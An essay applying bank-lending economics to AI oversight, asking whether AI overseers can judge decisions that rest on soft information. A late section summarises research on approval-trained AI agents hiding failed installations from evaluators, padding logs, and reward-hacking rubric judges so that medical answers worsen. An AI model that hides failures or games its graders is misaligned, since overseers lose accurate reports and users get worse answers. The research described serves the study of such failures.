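# Can AI overseers judge decisions that rest on soft, uncodified information?

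## Hard information, soft information and what an overseer can check

Organisations often have one party check the decisions of another. For example, a head office reviews the loans a branch wants to make, and a court reviews a regulator's new rule. The overseer is the party that checks the decision and can approve, reject or correct it, and the decision-maker is the party whose decision is checked. Either can now be an AI system. An overseer usually works from a record, which is all the written or stored information about the case that the overseer can read. But some decisions rest partly on information that never reaches the record, such as an impression of somebody's character. Economists who study banks call this soft information, and for several decades they have studied what happens to it when the power to decide moves away from the people who gathered it.

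Suppose the owner of a small hardware shop applies for a loan. Her accounts show two weak years in a row, but the loan officer at her branch, who has dealt with her for eight years, recommends the loan anyway. He thinks she is honest. He remembers that in the worse of the two years she paid a wholesaler out of her own savings rather than let the debt go unpaid. He has heard that the rival shop across the street will close next month. When he talks with her about stock and prices, he can tell, without quite knowing how, that she runs the business well. The file holds only the accounts, a payment history and a one-line recommendation, and an AI overseer that has only the file must approve or reject the loan.

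Private information is everything relevant that the officer knows and the overseer does not. There are several kinds, which differ in how fully anyone could ever record them in the file.

### What makes information hard or soft

Liberti and Petersen's (2018) survey of the finance literature, *Information*, separates hard from soft information by three traits. Hard information is almost always numerical, while soft information is usually communicated as text, such as opinions, rumours or a manager's plans. Hard information keeps its meaning outside the setting where it was collected. It also lets one person collect the information and another make the decision, whereas with soft information the same person often does both.

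A number is hard information only if different people interpret it the same way. As Liberti and Petersen put it, "Your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine." A sales figure of $10 million passes that test well enough. If the officer entered "honesty: 4 out of 5" on a form, the entry would still be soft, because one colleague might give a 4 to everyone who pays on time and another might never have given one. To interpret the score, a reader would also need to know who gave it and what he had seen.

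Timing also makes soft information hard to record. When the shop owner paid her wholesaler, the officer had no loan application from her and no reason to make a note. Liberti and Petersen observe that people often learn which of their experiences matter only when a decision comes up, and nobody can catalogue information well without knowing what it is for. Forms have the same limit, because they have boxes only for what their designers foresaw.

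Hard and soft information are the ends of a continuum. The shop's bank balance lies close to the hard end. Its accounts are a little softer, since someone had to judge what the unsold stock is worth. The officer's notes are softer still, and his unwritten impression is the softest of the four. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008), a study of corporate loan files at a bank in Argentina, calls the letter grades that officers gave to a firm's management "subjective" rather than soft, because on a strict definition nobody could write soft information down, and no researcher could study it.

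Contract economists similarly distinguish observable information from verifiable information. If the branch manager has also met the shop owner a few times, her honesty may be observable to both him and the officer. It is verifiable only if a third party who was not there could confirm it and would understand it as they do. The AI overseer is such a third party, and it can verify her payment history but not her honesty. Adding "she is honest" to the file would tell the overseer what the officer claims but give it no way to confirm the claim.

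### Tacit, local and merely unrecorded knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person or system uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the cyclist who keeps his balance without knowing how. Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up, and that the performance breaks down if attention shifts to the clues themselves. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of the time assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but Polanyi remarks that the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others.

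The officer's sense that the shop owner is in control of her business is tacit in this way. If the bank asked him for reasons, he would give some (she knows her margins, she doesn't over-order), but these would also be true of many shopkeepers who later failed. Polanyi accepts that analysis can identify some of the clues, as studies of athletes' movements do, but he thinks the result is always incomplete.

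Information can be soft without being tacit. Knowledge is tacit when the person who has it can't put it into words, whereas information is soft when the person who receives it can't rely on it without having been there. Suppose the owner once told the officer, over coffee, that she would sell her car rather than miss a payment. He can repeat the sentence word for word, so it is not tacit. It is still soft, because its value depends on her tone, the occasion and his skill at judging such remarks.

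Tacit skill can also produce a hard result. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. A team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million for the quality factor, the standard measure of this. Any physicist knows what that number means, but obtaining it requires hanging the crystal from a thread so that almost no energy leaks away. This skill was so hard to pass on that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurement.

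The closing of the rival shop, by contrast, is local knowledge, which Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, and his examples are an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes his living from half-empty steamers. Anyone could state such facts in a sentence. They stay with what Hayek calls the "man on the spot" because they change from day to day, and because statisticians produce totals by lumping together things that differ in place and quality, when those differences may be the ones that matter. Hayek concluded that the planner must find some way to leave the decision to the person who has the knowledge.

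Stein (2015), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, takes his notion of soft information directly from this passage. The match is not exact, because an empty hold means the same to everyone and a stranger could go and look at it. The overseer's bank could confirm with one telephone call to the landlord that the rival shop is closing, but only if somebody knew to call this month.

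Distant decision-makers have gained most from access to local knowledge of that sort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes much local and tacit knowledge codifiable, so that a firm's centre can store and use it. At Walmart, for example, analysts at headquarters can use machine learning and till data to learn things about local stock and customers that once only a shopkeeper knew. AI systems can also pick up tacit know-how, they say, from transcripts and other traces of experts at work. The Walmart example is the easier of the two because tills produce hard information to begin with, whereas eight years of conversation in a hardware shop left no such data.

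That leaves the payment to the wholesaler, a plain fact that the officer can state and that an old invoice and a bank statement would prove, but that nobody wrote down. Collins's list of what scientists learn by visiting each other's laboratories helps to explain why such gaps occur even among people with nothing to hide. The writer may have no room for a detail, or may not realise that the reader needs it, while the reader does not know what to ask. An overseer that can question the officer, as well as read what he submitted, could close many such gaps with little effort. Questions would help much less with other things on Collins's list, such as what one person can only show another, or habits whose importance neither has noticed.

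### Hardening: the early credit bureaus

People convert soft information into scores, categories or standard text that others can use. Liberti and Petersen call this hardening and cite the American credit bureau as one historical example.

Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant who had failed in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency (later R. G. Dun) in New York in 1841. City wholesalers were selling on credit to shopkeepers they had never met, and he offered to tell them whom they could trust. *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011) describes how the agency worked. Local attorneys sent in written reports on the traders in their towns. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers and read them aloud to subscribers who came to the office with a ticket. This reduced the risk of libel suits and kept the reports from people who had not paid. In 1857 a competitor, John Bradstreet, published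 a book of ratings. Dun eventually published its own, which gave each firm one rating for capital and another for willingness to pay.

A merchant in New York could now act on the opinion of an attorney in Ohio without knowing the details behind it. But the detailed private reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did, according to historical research by Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen that Liberti and Petersen cite. Lipartito goes further and finds little evidence that the ratings predicted failure, or even that two agencies would rate the same firm alike. The scale was part of the problem. The agency felt unable to give a small shop an A for credit when A was also the best it could give to Marshall Field, the giant Chicago retailer. Yet a lower letter made a small shop look unwilling to pay, and would have done the same to the hardware shop's owner.

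The comparison may overstate how much information a rating has to lose. The agencies earned money from the detailed reports, so they had a motive to keep the ratings crude, and a better-designed rating might have lost less. On the other hand, the private reports were already partly hardened. An attorney had put his impressions into words, and whatever he could not or did not write was missing from both the ledger and the rating book. The research therefore measures what was lost in turning a narrative into a letter grade, but not what was lost when the attorney wrote the narrative. An AI overseer can now largely avoid the first loss, because a language model can read the whole ledger entry for every borrower, but the second loss remains.

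Liberti and Petersen add that hardening information does little damage when it is the final step. A bank that reduces its impressions to a yes or a no loses nothing important if no later decision depends on those impressions. But oversight is a later decision, and by the time the shop owner's case reaches the AI overseer, eight years of contact have been reduced to one line.

### Why information does not reach the overseer

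Liberti and Mian group theories of how organisations lose information by whether the problem lies in gathering it, reporting it honestly or communicating it.

A loan officer may never gather soft information if somebody else will make the decision and may well disregard his impressions. He then has little reason to spend an afternoon at a hardware shop getting to know the business. Stein built a model on the idea that people show less initiative when they lack authority. Where this holds, questioning the officer will not produce the missing information, because nobody has collected it.

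The loan officer may also have the information but slant it, since he is lending the bank's money and may like the owner or want to meet a sales target. Economists call it an agency problem when a decision-maker's interests conflict with those of the people he decides for. Theory predicts that a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's will deliberately make his reports less precise. The credit bureaus had this problem from the start. Dun's attorneys reported without pay, hoping that the agency's clients would hire them to collect the debts when a trader failed. According to Lipartito, retailers complained that the men who judged them stood to profit from their ruin.

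Soft information is also hard to communicate. A loan committee has limited time for each case, and the higher a case goes in a large organisation, the more its staff have to condense it. Tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words, however much time the reader has.

Liberti and Mian found that distant managers relied less on officers' subjective grades, but they do not try to say which mechanism was responsible. All three mechanisms predict that pattern. They call for different remedies, however, and AI does not affect them equally. It most directly makes communication easier. If an AI overseer can read forty pages of notes on every applicant, the officer no longer has to summarize the shop owner in one line. This is an inference rather than a finding of either paper. Liberti and Mian wrote before such AI readers existed, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI expands the capacity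 to process information, but they are concerned with who should own and control a firm's assets.

The effect on the other two problems is less certain. An officer who believes that someone will read his notes might take more trouble to learn things worth noting, but he might not if the overseer rejects weak accounts regardless. Forty pages also give an officer with a motive to shade the facts more room to argue his case. Having a patient reader does not help the officer convey what he cannot express.

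### Substance, procedure and results

An overseer can examine the substance of a decision, in this case whether the shop owner is a good risk. It can examine the procedure and the stated reasons by checking whether the officer visited the shop, declared any personal interest, stayed within his lending limit and gave a coherent argument. Or it can examine how the loans he recommended turned out over many cases.

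The AI overseer is badly placed to judge the substance of a lending decision. If it decides the case afresh from the file, it will probably refuse the loan, and it will do the same to every sound borrower who looks weak on paper. Liberti and Petersen identify these borrowers as the ones who stand to lose when lenders move to hard information.

Courts that review expert agencies have long faced a similar problem, since a judge cannot redo an agency's emissions modelling. Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American law adapted. Agencies must keep a record, give reasons and disclose the information that a reviewer needs, and courts increasingly rely on these "procedural proxies" instead of reviewing the substance. When judges do review the substance,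 they often ask whether the decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct. These procedures create a lot of paperwork. One revision of an air-quality standard, which changed a single number, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

Caputo hopes that AI will let courts test an agency's reasoning more directly, by translating technical material and showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on. This seems plausible for agencies, because much of the material that judges struggle with is in the record and is just long and difficult. But the shop owner's file is short and any clerk could follow it, so a better ability to read would help little there.

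An AI check of real loan files shows both the use and the limits of the procedural approach. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria using a large language model (LLM), Claude Opus 4.8. The model split the bank's 50-page corporate lending policy into separate rules, then checked 11 applications against 36 of them, for a total of 396 checks. It correctly flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about and found others that reviewers had overlooked. It missed one exception because it could not determine whether a list of conditions at the end of an application applied to the new loan or an old one. It also raised false alarms, though how many is unclear because an expert reviewed only selected findings.

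The prototype could answer "missing information" instead of guessing, which it did 25 times, or request manual review, which it did twice. Most of the missing items were in other documents that it could not access, so the gaps were in information that a rule already covered. When the model extracted the rules, it also discarded any paragraph of the policy that had no counterpart in the sample applications. A system of this design could report that the hardware shop's file lacks a required financial analysis, but it could not assess the officer's faith in the owner. None of its verdicts would alert the bank that the officer knows something no rule covers. Voboril accepts that some rules call for business judgement, and presents the tool as an aid to human reviewers.

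Judging an officer by results is attractive because the overseer doesn't need to know why the officer is right, only how often. Bunk's *Rate the Room* reproduces an early advertisement for Tappan's credit agency, in an excerpt from a history of credit rating. The advertisement invited any merchant to bring a list of his bad debts since 1841 and see how the agency's books had described those debtors when he sold them the goods. The test was useful but incomplete. A list of bad debts can reveal only the bad debtors the agency failed to flag, so an agency that condemned every trader would have passed.

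A fair test has to include many borrowers who repaid, since a single repaid loan is almost no evidence about the officer's judgement. Researchers have run such tests on loan officers' discretion, their freedom to depart from what a rule or model recommends. Liberti and Petersen read these studies as showing that discretion did not improve decisions in the documented cases. At a German savings bank, for instance, researchers found no evidence that loans approved on discretion performed differently from the others. That result is open to interpretation, because if the discretionary loans had weaker files, performing as well as the rest would suggest that the officers had chosen well.

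Loans also take years to go bad. The sapphire physicists found a faster way to judge an expert. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in the Moscow laboratory, and one of the Russians then worked for a week in theirs. Neither visit produced a high reading, and the group kept failing into early 1999. They still believed the Russian results, and in June 1999, with the Russian back in Glasgow, they finally obtained a high reading. Collins asked the group's leader why he had never doubted the Russian. The leader recalled that, as they sat at the apparatus, the Russian would say that a certain change would make things worse, and when they made the change, it did. They could check each of these small predictions within hours. A finished loan file contains no such predictions, but a bank could ask its officers to write them down, for example that the shop owner will clear her overdraft by March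 or that her sales will rise once the rival closes.

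## A model of why loan officers stop gathering what they cannot pass on

Testing an officer's results or predictions is useful only if he has learned something that the file does not show, and an officer who expects head office to overrule him may not bother to learn it. Stein (2000) modeled when this happens in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2002.

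His example is a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If the officer runs his own small bank, he can count on having money to lend, so he can use whatever he learns about local borrowers. If he works for a large bank, he may spend months getting to know them and then have his budget cut because someone above him thinks prospects are better in Tulsa. He cannot prove that his borrowers deserve the money, because what he knows about them is soft. He expects this, so he learns less about them in the first place.

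### Two divisions and four units of capital

The firm in Stein's model has two divisions, each with a manager and two projects. Each project is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the others. The firm has four units of capital to share among the four projects, and each project can receive zero, one or two units.

A good project earns g(1) on one unit of capital and g(2) on two. A bad project earns b(1) on one unit. Stein suggests g(1) = 0.10, g(2) = 0.19 and b(1) = 0.05, so a dollar in a bad project still yields a net gain of five cents. The second unit in a good project adds 0.09, slightly less than the first but more than the 0.05 it would earn in a bad project. A manager with two units, one good project and one bad one should therefore put both units in the good project.

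He first has to find out which is which. Effort raises his chance of learning the state of both his projects, but he dislikes exerting it, and if his research fails he learns nothing. Stein also assumes that managers are empire builders, who want the largest possible output from the assets under their control. A manager will use his capital as well as he can, but he always wants more of it. If the chief executive asks about his projects, he will say that both are good, as every manager would, so she learns nothing by asking. She also can't pay him to be honest, because Stein's managers do not respond to money.

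The chief executive can do her own research, but with four projects to follow, she learns only coarse facts. With probability q, she finds out whether either division is a "star", meaning that both its projects are good. She cannot tell whether a division that is not a star has one good project or none.

### What a manager gains from research

Under decentralization, each manager receives two units of capital for certain and the chief executive stays out of it. Research changes what a manager does only if he has one good project and one bad one, which happens half the time. Without research he puts one unit in each and earns g(1) + b(1) = 0.15. With it, he puts both units in the good project and earns g(2) = 0.19. If his projects are both good or both bad, he does best to split the capital evenly, as he would have done anyway. On average, then, being informed is worth

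(g(2) − g(1) − b(1))/2 = (0.19 − 0.10 − 0.05)/2 = 0.02.

In a hierarchy, the chief executive can move capital between divisions. If she learns that exactly one division is a star, she gives it all four units, because it then earns 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. Leaving two units with each division would earn the firm 0.36 on average, even when the other manager knows his projects. Giving three units to the star and one to the other division would earn about 0.373.

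This hurts the manager with one good project and one bad one, the only kind of manager who can use research. If the chief executive's research always succeeds (q = 1), this manager gets no capital in the quarter of cases where the other division is a star, so the value of being informed falls by a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.015. In general, it is 0.02 × (1 − q/4). Managers of star divisions do not make up the difference, because with four units they put two in each project whether or not they have done any research.

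A manager weighs the effort against his share of this gain, so he puts in less effort in the hierarchy. How much less depends on how strongly effort raises his chance of success, which Stein does not specify.

### When discouragement costs more than it saves

The hierarchy also has an advantage, because it can send capital to the stronger division. To show that discouragement can outweigh this advantage, Stein takes a limiting case in which managers are fully informed under decentralization and do no research in the hierarchy, while the chief executive always spots the stars. His formulas and returns give the outputs below for this case and, for comparison, some others.

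| Arrangement | Who is informed | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| First best | A single planner who knows all four projects | 0.35 |
| Hierarchy without discouragement | The chief executive and both managers | 0.3475 |
| Decentralization | Both managers | 0.34 |
| Hierarchy with full discouragement | The chief executive only | 0.3175 |
| No research | Nobody | 0.30 |

The limiting case is extreme, because cutting the gain from research by a quarter takes the managers from complete knowledge to none. The same formulas also cover milder cases. If independent managers would always be informed, decentralization does better as long as the hierarchy lowers their chance of being informed below 75%. If independent managers would be informed less than about 44% of the time, the hierarchy does better no matter how much it discourages them from doing research. Stein therefore claims only that decentralization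 can produce more.

He also lets the chief executive choose how much research to do. Her interventions do the most harm when they take capital from a manager who knows how to use it, so she does less research when the managers do more. The managers likewise do less when she does more. The same firm could therefore settle into either of two patterns, which Stein calls "control-freak" and "laissez-faire", and it may get stuck in the worse one.

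### Formal and real authority

Stein took the idea that interference discourages initiative from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have formal authority without real authority. If she knows little about a case and her interests are close enough to her subordinate's, she does best to approve whatever he proposes, because she would probably choose something worse.

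In the model, the subordinate's effort matters only when the boss is uninformed. If she is informed with probability E, he works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E) times his benefit from his preferred project. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve his return on effort. He may also withhold facts that would help her investigate, since a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule him.

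So a boss can gain from being overworked. With too many cases to study, she will approve some bad proposals, but her subordinates have more reason to look for good ones. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In such cases, closer monitoring makes people behave better. By that distinction, checking loan files against a written lending policy, as the Erste Bank prototype did, should not discourage officers the way second-guessing their view of a borrower would.

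In Aghion and Tirole's model, losing authority discourages research in general. Stein's result is narrower, because managers who can prove what they find may work harder under a boss than on their own.

### When managers can prove good news

In this case, Stein assumes that the chief executive does no research and relies on the managers' reports. A manager whose research succeeds can prove his findings to her with probability z. Otherwise the findings remain soft, and he can use them only to decide how to spend whatever capital he gets.

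A manager who can prove that one or both of his projects are good shows her the proof. If he can prove only that both are bad, he keeps quiet. She can't be sure what his silence means, because he would also keep quiet if his research had failed or had produced nothing he could prove.

She can still draw a conclusion from it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose she thinks that a manager has provable findings half the time. Out of 200 divisions, 50 would have two bad projects, and all 50 managers would be silent. In the other 150, half the managers would show their proof and 75 would be silent. So 50 of the 125 silent divisions, or 40%, have two bad projects, compared with 25% of all divisions. If h is the chance that a manager has provable findings, the general formula is

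probability of two bad projects, given silence = 1/(4 − 3h).

At h = 0.9 the answer is already 77%, and as h approaches 1, silence amounts to an admission, because it protects a manager only while his boss thinks he might really have nothing to show.

Research is now much more attractive to a manager, because it can bring him more capital as well as help him allocate it. If he proves that both his projects are good and the other manager is silent, he gets at least three units. If the other manager proves that both of his are good, proving the same saves him from a cut. On average, being informed brings him at least z/4 units of extra capital, or 0.25 when z = 1. That is more than ten times the 0.02 he gains from allocating his capital better.

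Managers therefore do more research than they would under decentralization, and the firm produces more. Stein admits that this result is probably "too strong", because the hierarchy outperforms decentralization for every set of values he allows. He is more interested in how hierarchies perform with hard information compared with soft, and he expects them to do better with hard information even in a richer model. Banks that take over smaller ones tend to cut lending to small firms, which fits his account but could have other causes.

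### Too many reports

In practice, managers can often harden information by spending time on documents. Stein gives the example of a department chair who has already decided whom to hire but still collects outside letters. The chair may learn nothing from the letters, but they help him persuade a dean who knows less.

In Stein's model, each manager chooses between looking for soft information and looking for information he may be able to prove. Looking for provable information multiplies his chance of success by a factor β, which is less than 1. β is small when a project depends on something hard to document, such as a shop owner's honesty.

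A manager may choose documentation even when β is very small. With Stein's returns and z = 1, successful soft research is worth 0.02 to him and successful provable research is worth at least 0.27. He will prefer provable research whenever β is above 0.02/0.27, or about 0.074, so he would accept a 90% cut in his chance of learning anything in return for being able to prove what he learns.

This can leave the firm worse off. The capital that one manager wins with his report comes from the other manager, so the firm gains only the difference between what the two would have earned with it. Stein concludes that a hierarchy may suffer from hard-working managers who produce "the wrong kind of information" as well as from idle ones. Such a bank would have thick loan files, and its officers might look diligent to anyone who judged them by those files.

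### A human officer checked by an AI

None of this work models an AI overseer, so applying it to one requires inference. Several of Stein's assumptions seem to hold when an AI checks a human loan officer. Visiting the hardware shop takes the officer's time, the overseer cannot verify what he learned there, and he may want the loan approved whether or not it is sound.

The rivalry for capital in Stein's model fits loan review less well, because a manager in the model loses his budget when another division is stronger, whereas an overseer of loans usually approves or rejects each application separately. Separate decisions could discourage the officer more, since his visits matter most for borrowers who look weak on paper, and an overseer with only the file tends to reject them. If it rejected half of these borrowers, the visits would lose about half their value for lending decisions, and if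 it rejected all of them, the officer would have little reason to go.

Officers also once had protection from being overruled, because their bosses were too busy to read every file. An AI overseer can read them all, which removes that protection. But the files don't contain the soft information, so the AI is still not informed in Aghion and Tirole's sense. By their logic, it should often defer to the officer, as long as his interests are reasonably close to the bank's. The danger is that it overrules him as often as an informed boss would, without the information she would have.

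*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recounts a model by Athey and colleagues in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel" if an AI frequently makes the decision. A firm may then do better to leave decisions with people, even when the AI predicts more accurately. People may also do less research when an AI only advises them. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who makes the final decision but sees the AI's advice before choosing how much to investigate. They prove that if only two states of the world are possible, such as a borrower repaying or not, the advice never lowers the average quality of the decision, because it makes up for anything the person misses by investigating less.

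With three states, that guarantee fails. In Chen and colleagues' example, a treatment greatly helps severely ill patients, slightly helps low-risk ones and harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though the tests she would have run without it would have led to better treatment on average. Lending can easily have a third state, such as a borrower who can manage a small loan but not a large one. The proofs also assume that people know how accurate the advice is and reason perfectly, so real loan officers could do worse even with two states.

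An AI overseer might keep to a policy of checking claims and punishing exaggeration, which Stein's chief executive cannot do. She could threaten to cut the budget of any manager she catches in a lie, but the cut would sometimes deprive good projects of money, so she would be tempted not to make it. If all managers were honest, she would also have no reason to go on checking. A bank could instruct an AI to check a fixed share of claims and penalize every lie it finds. That would work for the payment to the wholesaler, which the officer can support with an invoice, but not for his belief that the owner is honest.

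### An AI agent trained on its overseer's approval

Effort and ambition need a different interpretation if an AI agent replaces the loan officer, because an agent may not dislike work or want a larger budget. But developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common, and the reward may be an overseer's approval. Suppose an agent telephones a borrower's suppliers and the overseer gives no weight to what they said. The calls would earn no extra reward, and if training also penalised long or expensive work, the agent would tend to stop making them. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental finding.

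*MONA* (2025), a training method that limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan, gives some support to the loan-officer model. The method adds to each step's immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. An agent trained this way is likely to learn only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer. This is an advantage for safety, because the method is meant to prevent agents from learning harmful plans that no overseer understands. But the same restriction could deprive a bank of useful behaviour from an agent that knows more than its overseer.

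*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer parallel to the silent manager and the padded report. In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while a human evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough when a message is missing, the agent learns in training to hide failed installations. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They call this overjustification. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if training on such a partial view leads the agent away from the best behaviour, the agent must show at least one of these two behaviours.

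In Stein's model, managers write too many reports because they want capital, even though the chief executive interprets silence correctly. In Lang and colleagues' model, the problem instead arises because the evaluator misjudges what she cannot see. If she reasoned ideally and knew exactly how the agent behaved, she would judge it correctly on average, and her approval would reward the right behaviour. Better inference by the overseer might therefore fix the problem in an agent trained only to earn approval, but it would not fix it in one that had also learned to compete for resources.

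Experiments with AI judges have produced something like Stein's excess documentation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, with another model marking each answer against a checklist. The score for covering a checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria written by physicians and not used in training. The answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

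The explanation resembles Stein's. Under a checklist that adds up points, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and it is far easier to produce. Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when a model met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. The damage also depended on the subject, since judges who saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing.

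A more accurate judge only partly solves the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong AI judge during training. The share of newly earned medical credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Even after training with the strong judge, evaluators without a checklist preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

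The models in these experiments were small, and they answered from a prompt without gathering information. The experiments are therefore evidence about excess documentation but not about whether an agent would stop making useful enquiries. Some of the reasons a human officer's information is soft also need not apply to an AI agent. A bank can record every call the agent makes and every page it reads, and can reward it for loans that borrowers repay rather than for getting loans approved. An overseer with the recording of a supplier's call could check what the supplier said, even if it could not tell whether he was right about the shop owner. But the agent may still misreport how confident it is in its conclusion, and the recording would not show whether it had.

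## Centralized bank lending: how distant managers used loan officers' judgments

Long before AI could make lending decisions, banks took many of them away from the officers who knew the borrowers, and a few banks have let economists study the results. Liberti and Mian obtained the credit files of a large multinational bank in Argentina. Its loan officers graded every company they dealt with, but for many companies a more senior manager decided how much to lend. This let Liberti and Mian measure how much an officer's grades influenced decision-makers at different distances from him.

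### What the files held

The files covered all 424 companies for which the bank approved corporate credit in 1998. These were large firms, with annual sales above 50 million pesos (then worth $50 million) and credit lines averaging $16.6 million. One of 26 loan officers visited each company, interviewed its managers and filled in a file as the bank's manual prescribed. Someone at one of five levels in the bank's hierarchy then made the final decision. Loan officers, at level 1, approved 27% of the firms. Officers at level 2 approved 37%, and more senior managers approved the rest.

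Each file had an objective part and a subjective part. The objective part contained the company's size and seven financial ratios from its audited accounts, such as debt as a share of capital. The officer had no discretion over these figures. In the subjective part, he scored the company from 1 to 7 on 18 questions about its management, competitive position, industry, attitude to risk and access to finance.

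The bank had tried to give each of these scores a standard meaning. A 3 for professionalism meant that the firm had professionals in some key positions, and a 5 meant that it had them in all key positions. But for a firm's "ability to act decisively", the published key describes both a 4 and a 5 as "Good, but Untested", so a manager would have had to know the officer to understand the difference.

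### Measuring the weight of a grade

The bank combined the scores into a subjective index and the audited figures into an objective one. Liberti and Mian put both on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a typical distance from the average. They then estimated this equation:

log(approved credit) = a + b₁M + b₂H + b₃(H × M) + b₄S + b₅(S × M) + error

H is the objective index and S the subjective index. M is 1 if a manager at level 3, 4 or 5 approved the credit, and 0 if someone at level 1 or 2 did. The interaction terms, H × M and S × M, let the weight of each index depend on the approval level. Both terms are 0 when M is 0, so the weight of the officer's grades is b₄ at the lower levels and b₄ + b₅ at the higher levels. If subjective grades lose meaning as they pass up the hierarchy, b₅ should be negative, and b₃ should be positive because managers rely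 more on the audited figures.

The estimates were 0.41 for b₄ and −0.43 for b₅, so the effect of the officer's grades went from large to almost zero. For the audited figures, b₂ was −0.04 and b₃ was 0.84. The table converts these into percentages.

| Change in the file | Effect on credit at levels 1 and 2 | Effect on credit at levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's grades one standard deviation better | 51% more | About zero |
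| Audited figures one standard deviation better | About zero | 123% more |

Surprisingly, companies with better accounts got no more credit at the lower levels than others with the same grades. Liberti and Mian suggest that officers who expected to decide a case themselves, or to have a close colleague decide it, had already factored the accounts into their grades. When Liberti and Mian left the grades out of the equation, better accounts went with more credit at the lower levels too.

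### Did different firms go to different levels?

Senior managers handled larger and riskier loans. An officer's impressions may be less informative about the companies seeking those loans. If so, managers would be right to give the impressions less weight, however well staff communicated within the bank.

The bank's rules helped Liberti and Mian test this. The manual fixed the approval level before the officer began his research, using 19 characteristics such as the size of the requested loan, the collateral and the central bank's credit score. When Liberti and Mian applied the manual themselves, they got the actual level for all 424 companies. The rules contain cut-offs, so two similar companies can go to different levels because one asked for slightly more money. Liberti and Mian added all 19 characteristics to the equation and let each one change the weight on both indices. This controlled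 for gradual differences in firms' size and risk, so they estimated the effect of hierarchy mainly from the jumps at the cut-offs.

Better officers might also have handled the firms that the branch could approve. To control for this, Liberti and Mian used loan-officer fixed effects, which give each officer his own baseline and weights on the two indices. This compares companies that were graded by the same officer but approved at different levels.

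The pattern held with both sets of controls (b₅ was −0.68 and b₃ was 0.82). The estimate of b₅, the figure for subjective grades, is imprecise, and values from about −0.1 to −1.3 would fit the data reasonably well. The drop was also larger for the more subjective grades (0.52 for management and competitive position) than for those an outsider could partly check (0.23 for matters such as industry trends and access to finance).

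The files omit every company that the bank turned down. The study therefore shows how distance changed the size of credit lines, but not whether distant managers rejected more firms that had weak accounts but a strong recommendation. The hardware shop is such a firm, and an AI overseer might reject it.

### The break between levels 2 and 3

The weight on an officer's grades dropped sharply between levels 2 and 3 of the hierarchy. If each step up had lost a little information, the decline would have been gradual. In estimates with officer fixed effects, the weight at level 2 was 0.12 lower than at level 1, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The weights at levels 3, 4 and 5 were 0.87, 0.91 and 0.88 lower than at level 1.

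Geography may explain this. Level 2 approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at levels 4 and 5 never did, and some worked abroad. At level 3, the approver worked in the officer's branch for 17 companies and elsewhere for 37. Among these 54 companies, distant approvers relied more on audited figures and apparently less on officers' grades. But the estimated drop in reliance on grades was 0.36, with a standard error of 0.38, so that difference alone could easily be due to chance. The sharp break at level 3 is stronger evidence that location matters.

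Managers also discounted the grades less when the officer had worked at the bank for at least seven years. The fixed effects compare each veteran's own cases at different levels, which rules out the simplest explanation, that veterans wrote better grades for everybody. However, the result is fragile, because it loses statistical significance if "experienced" means above the median of six years.

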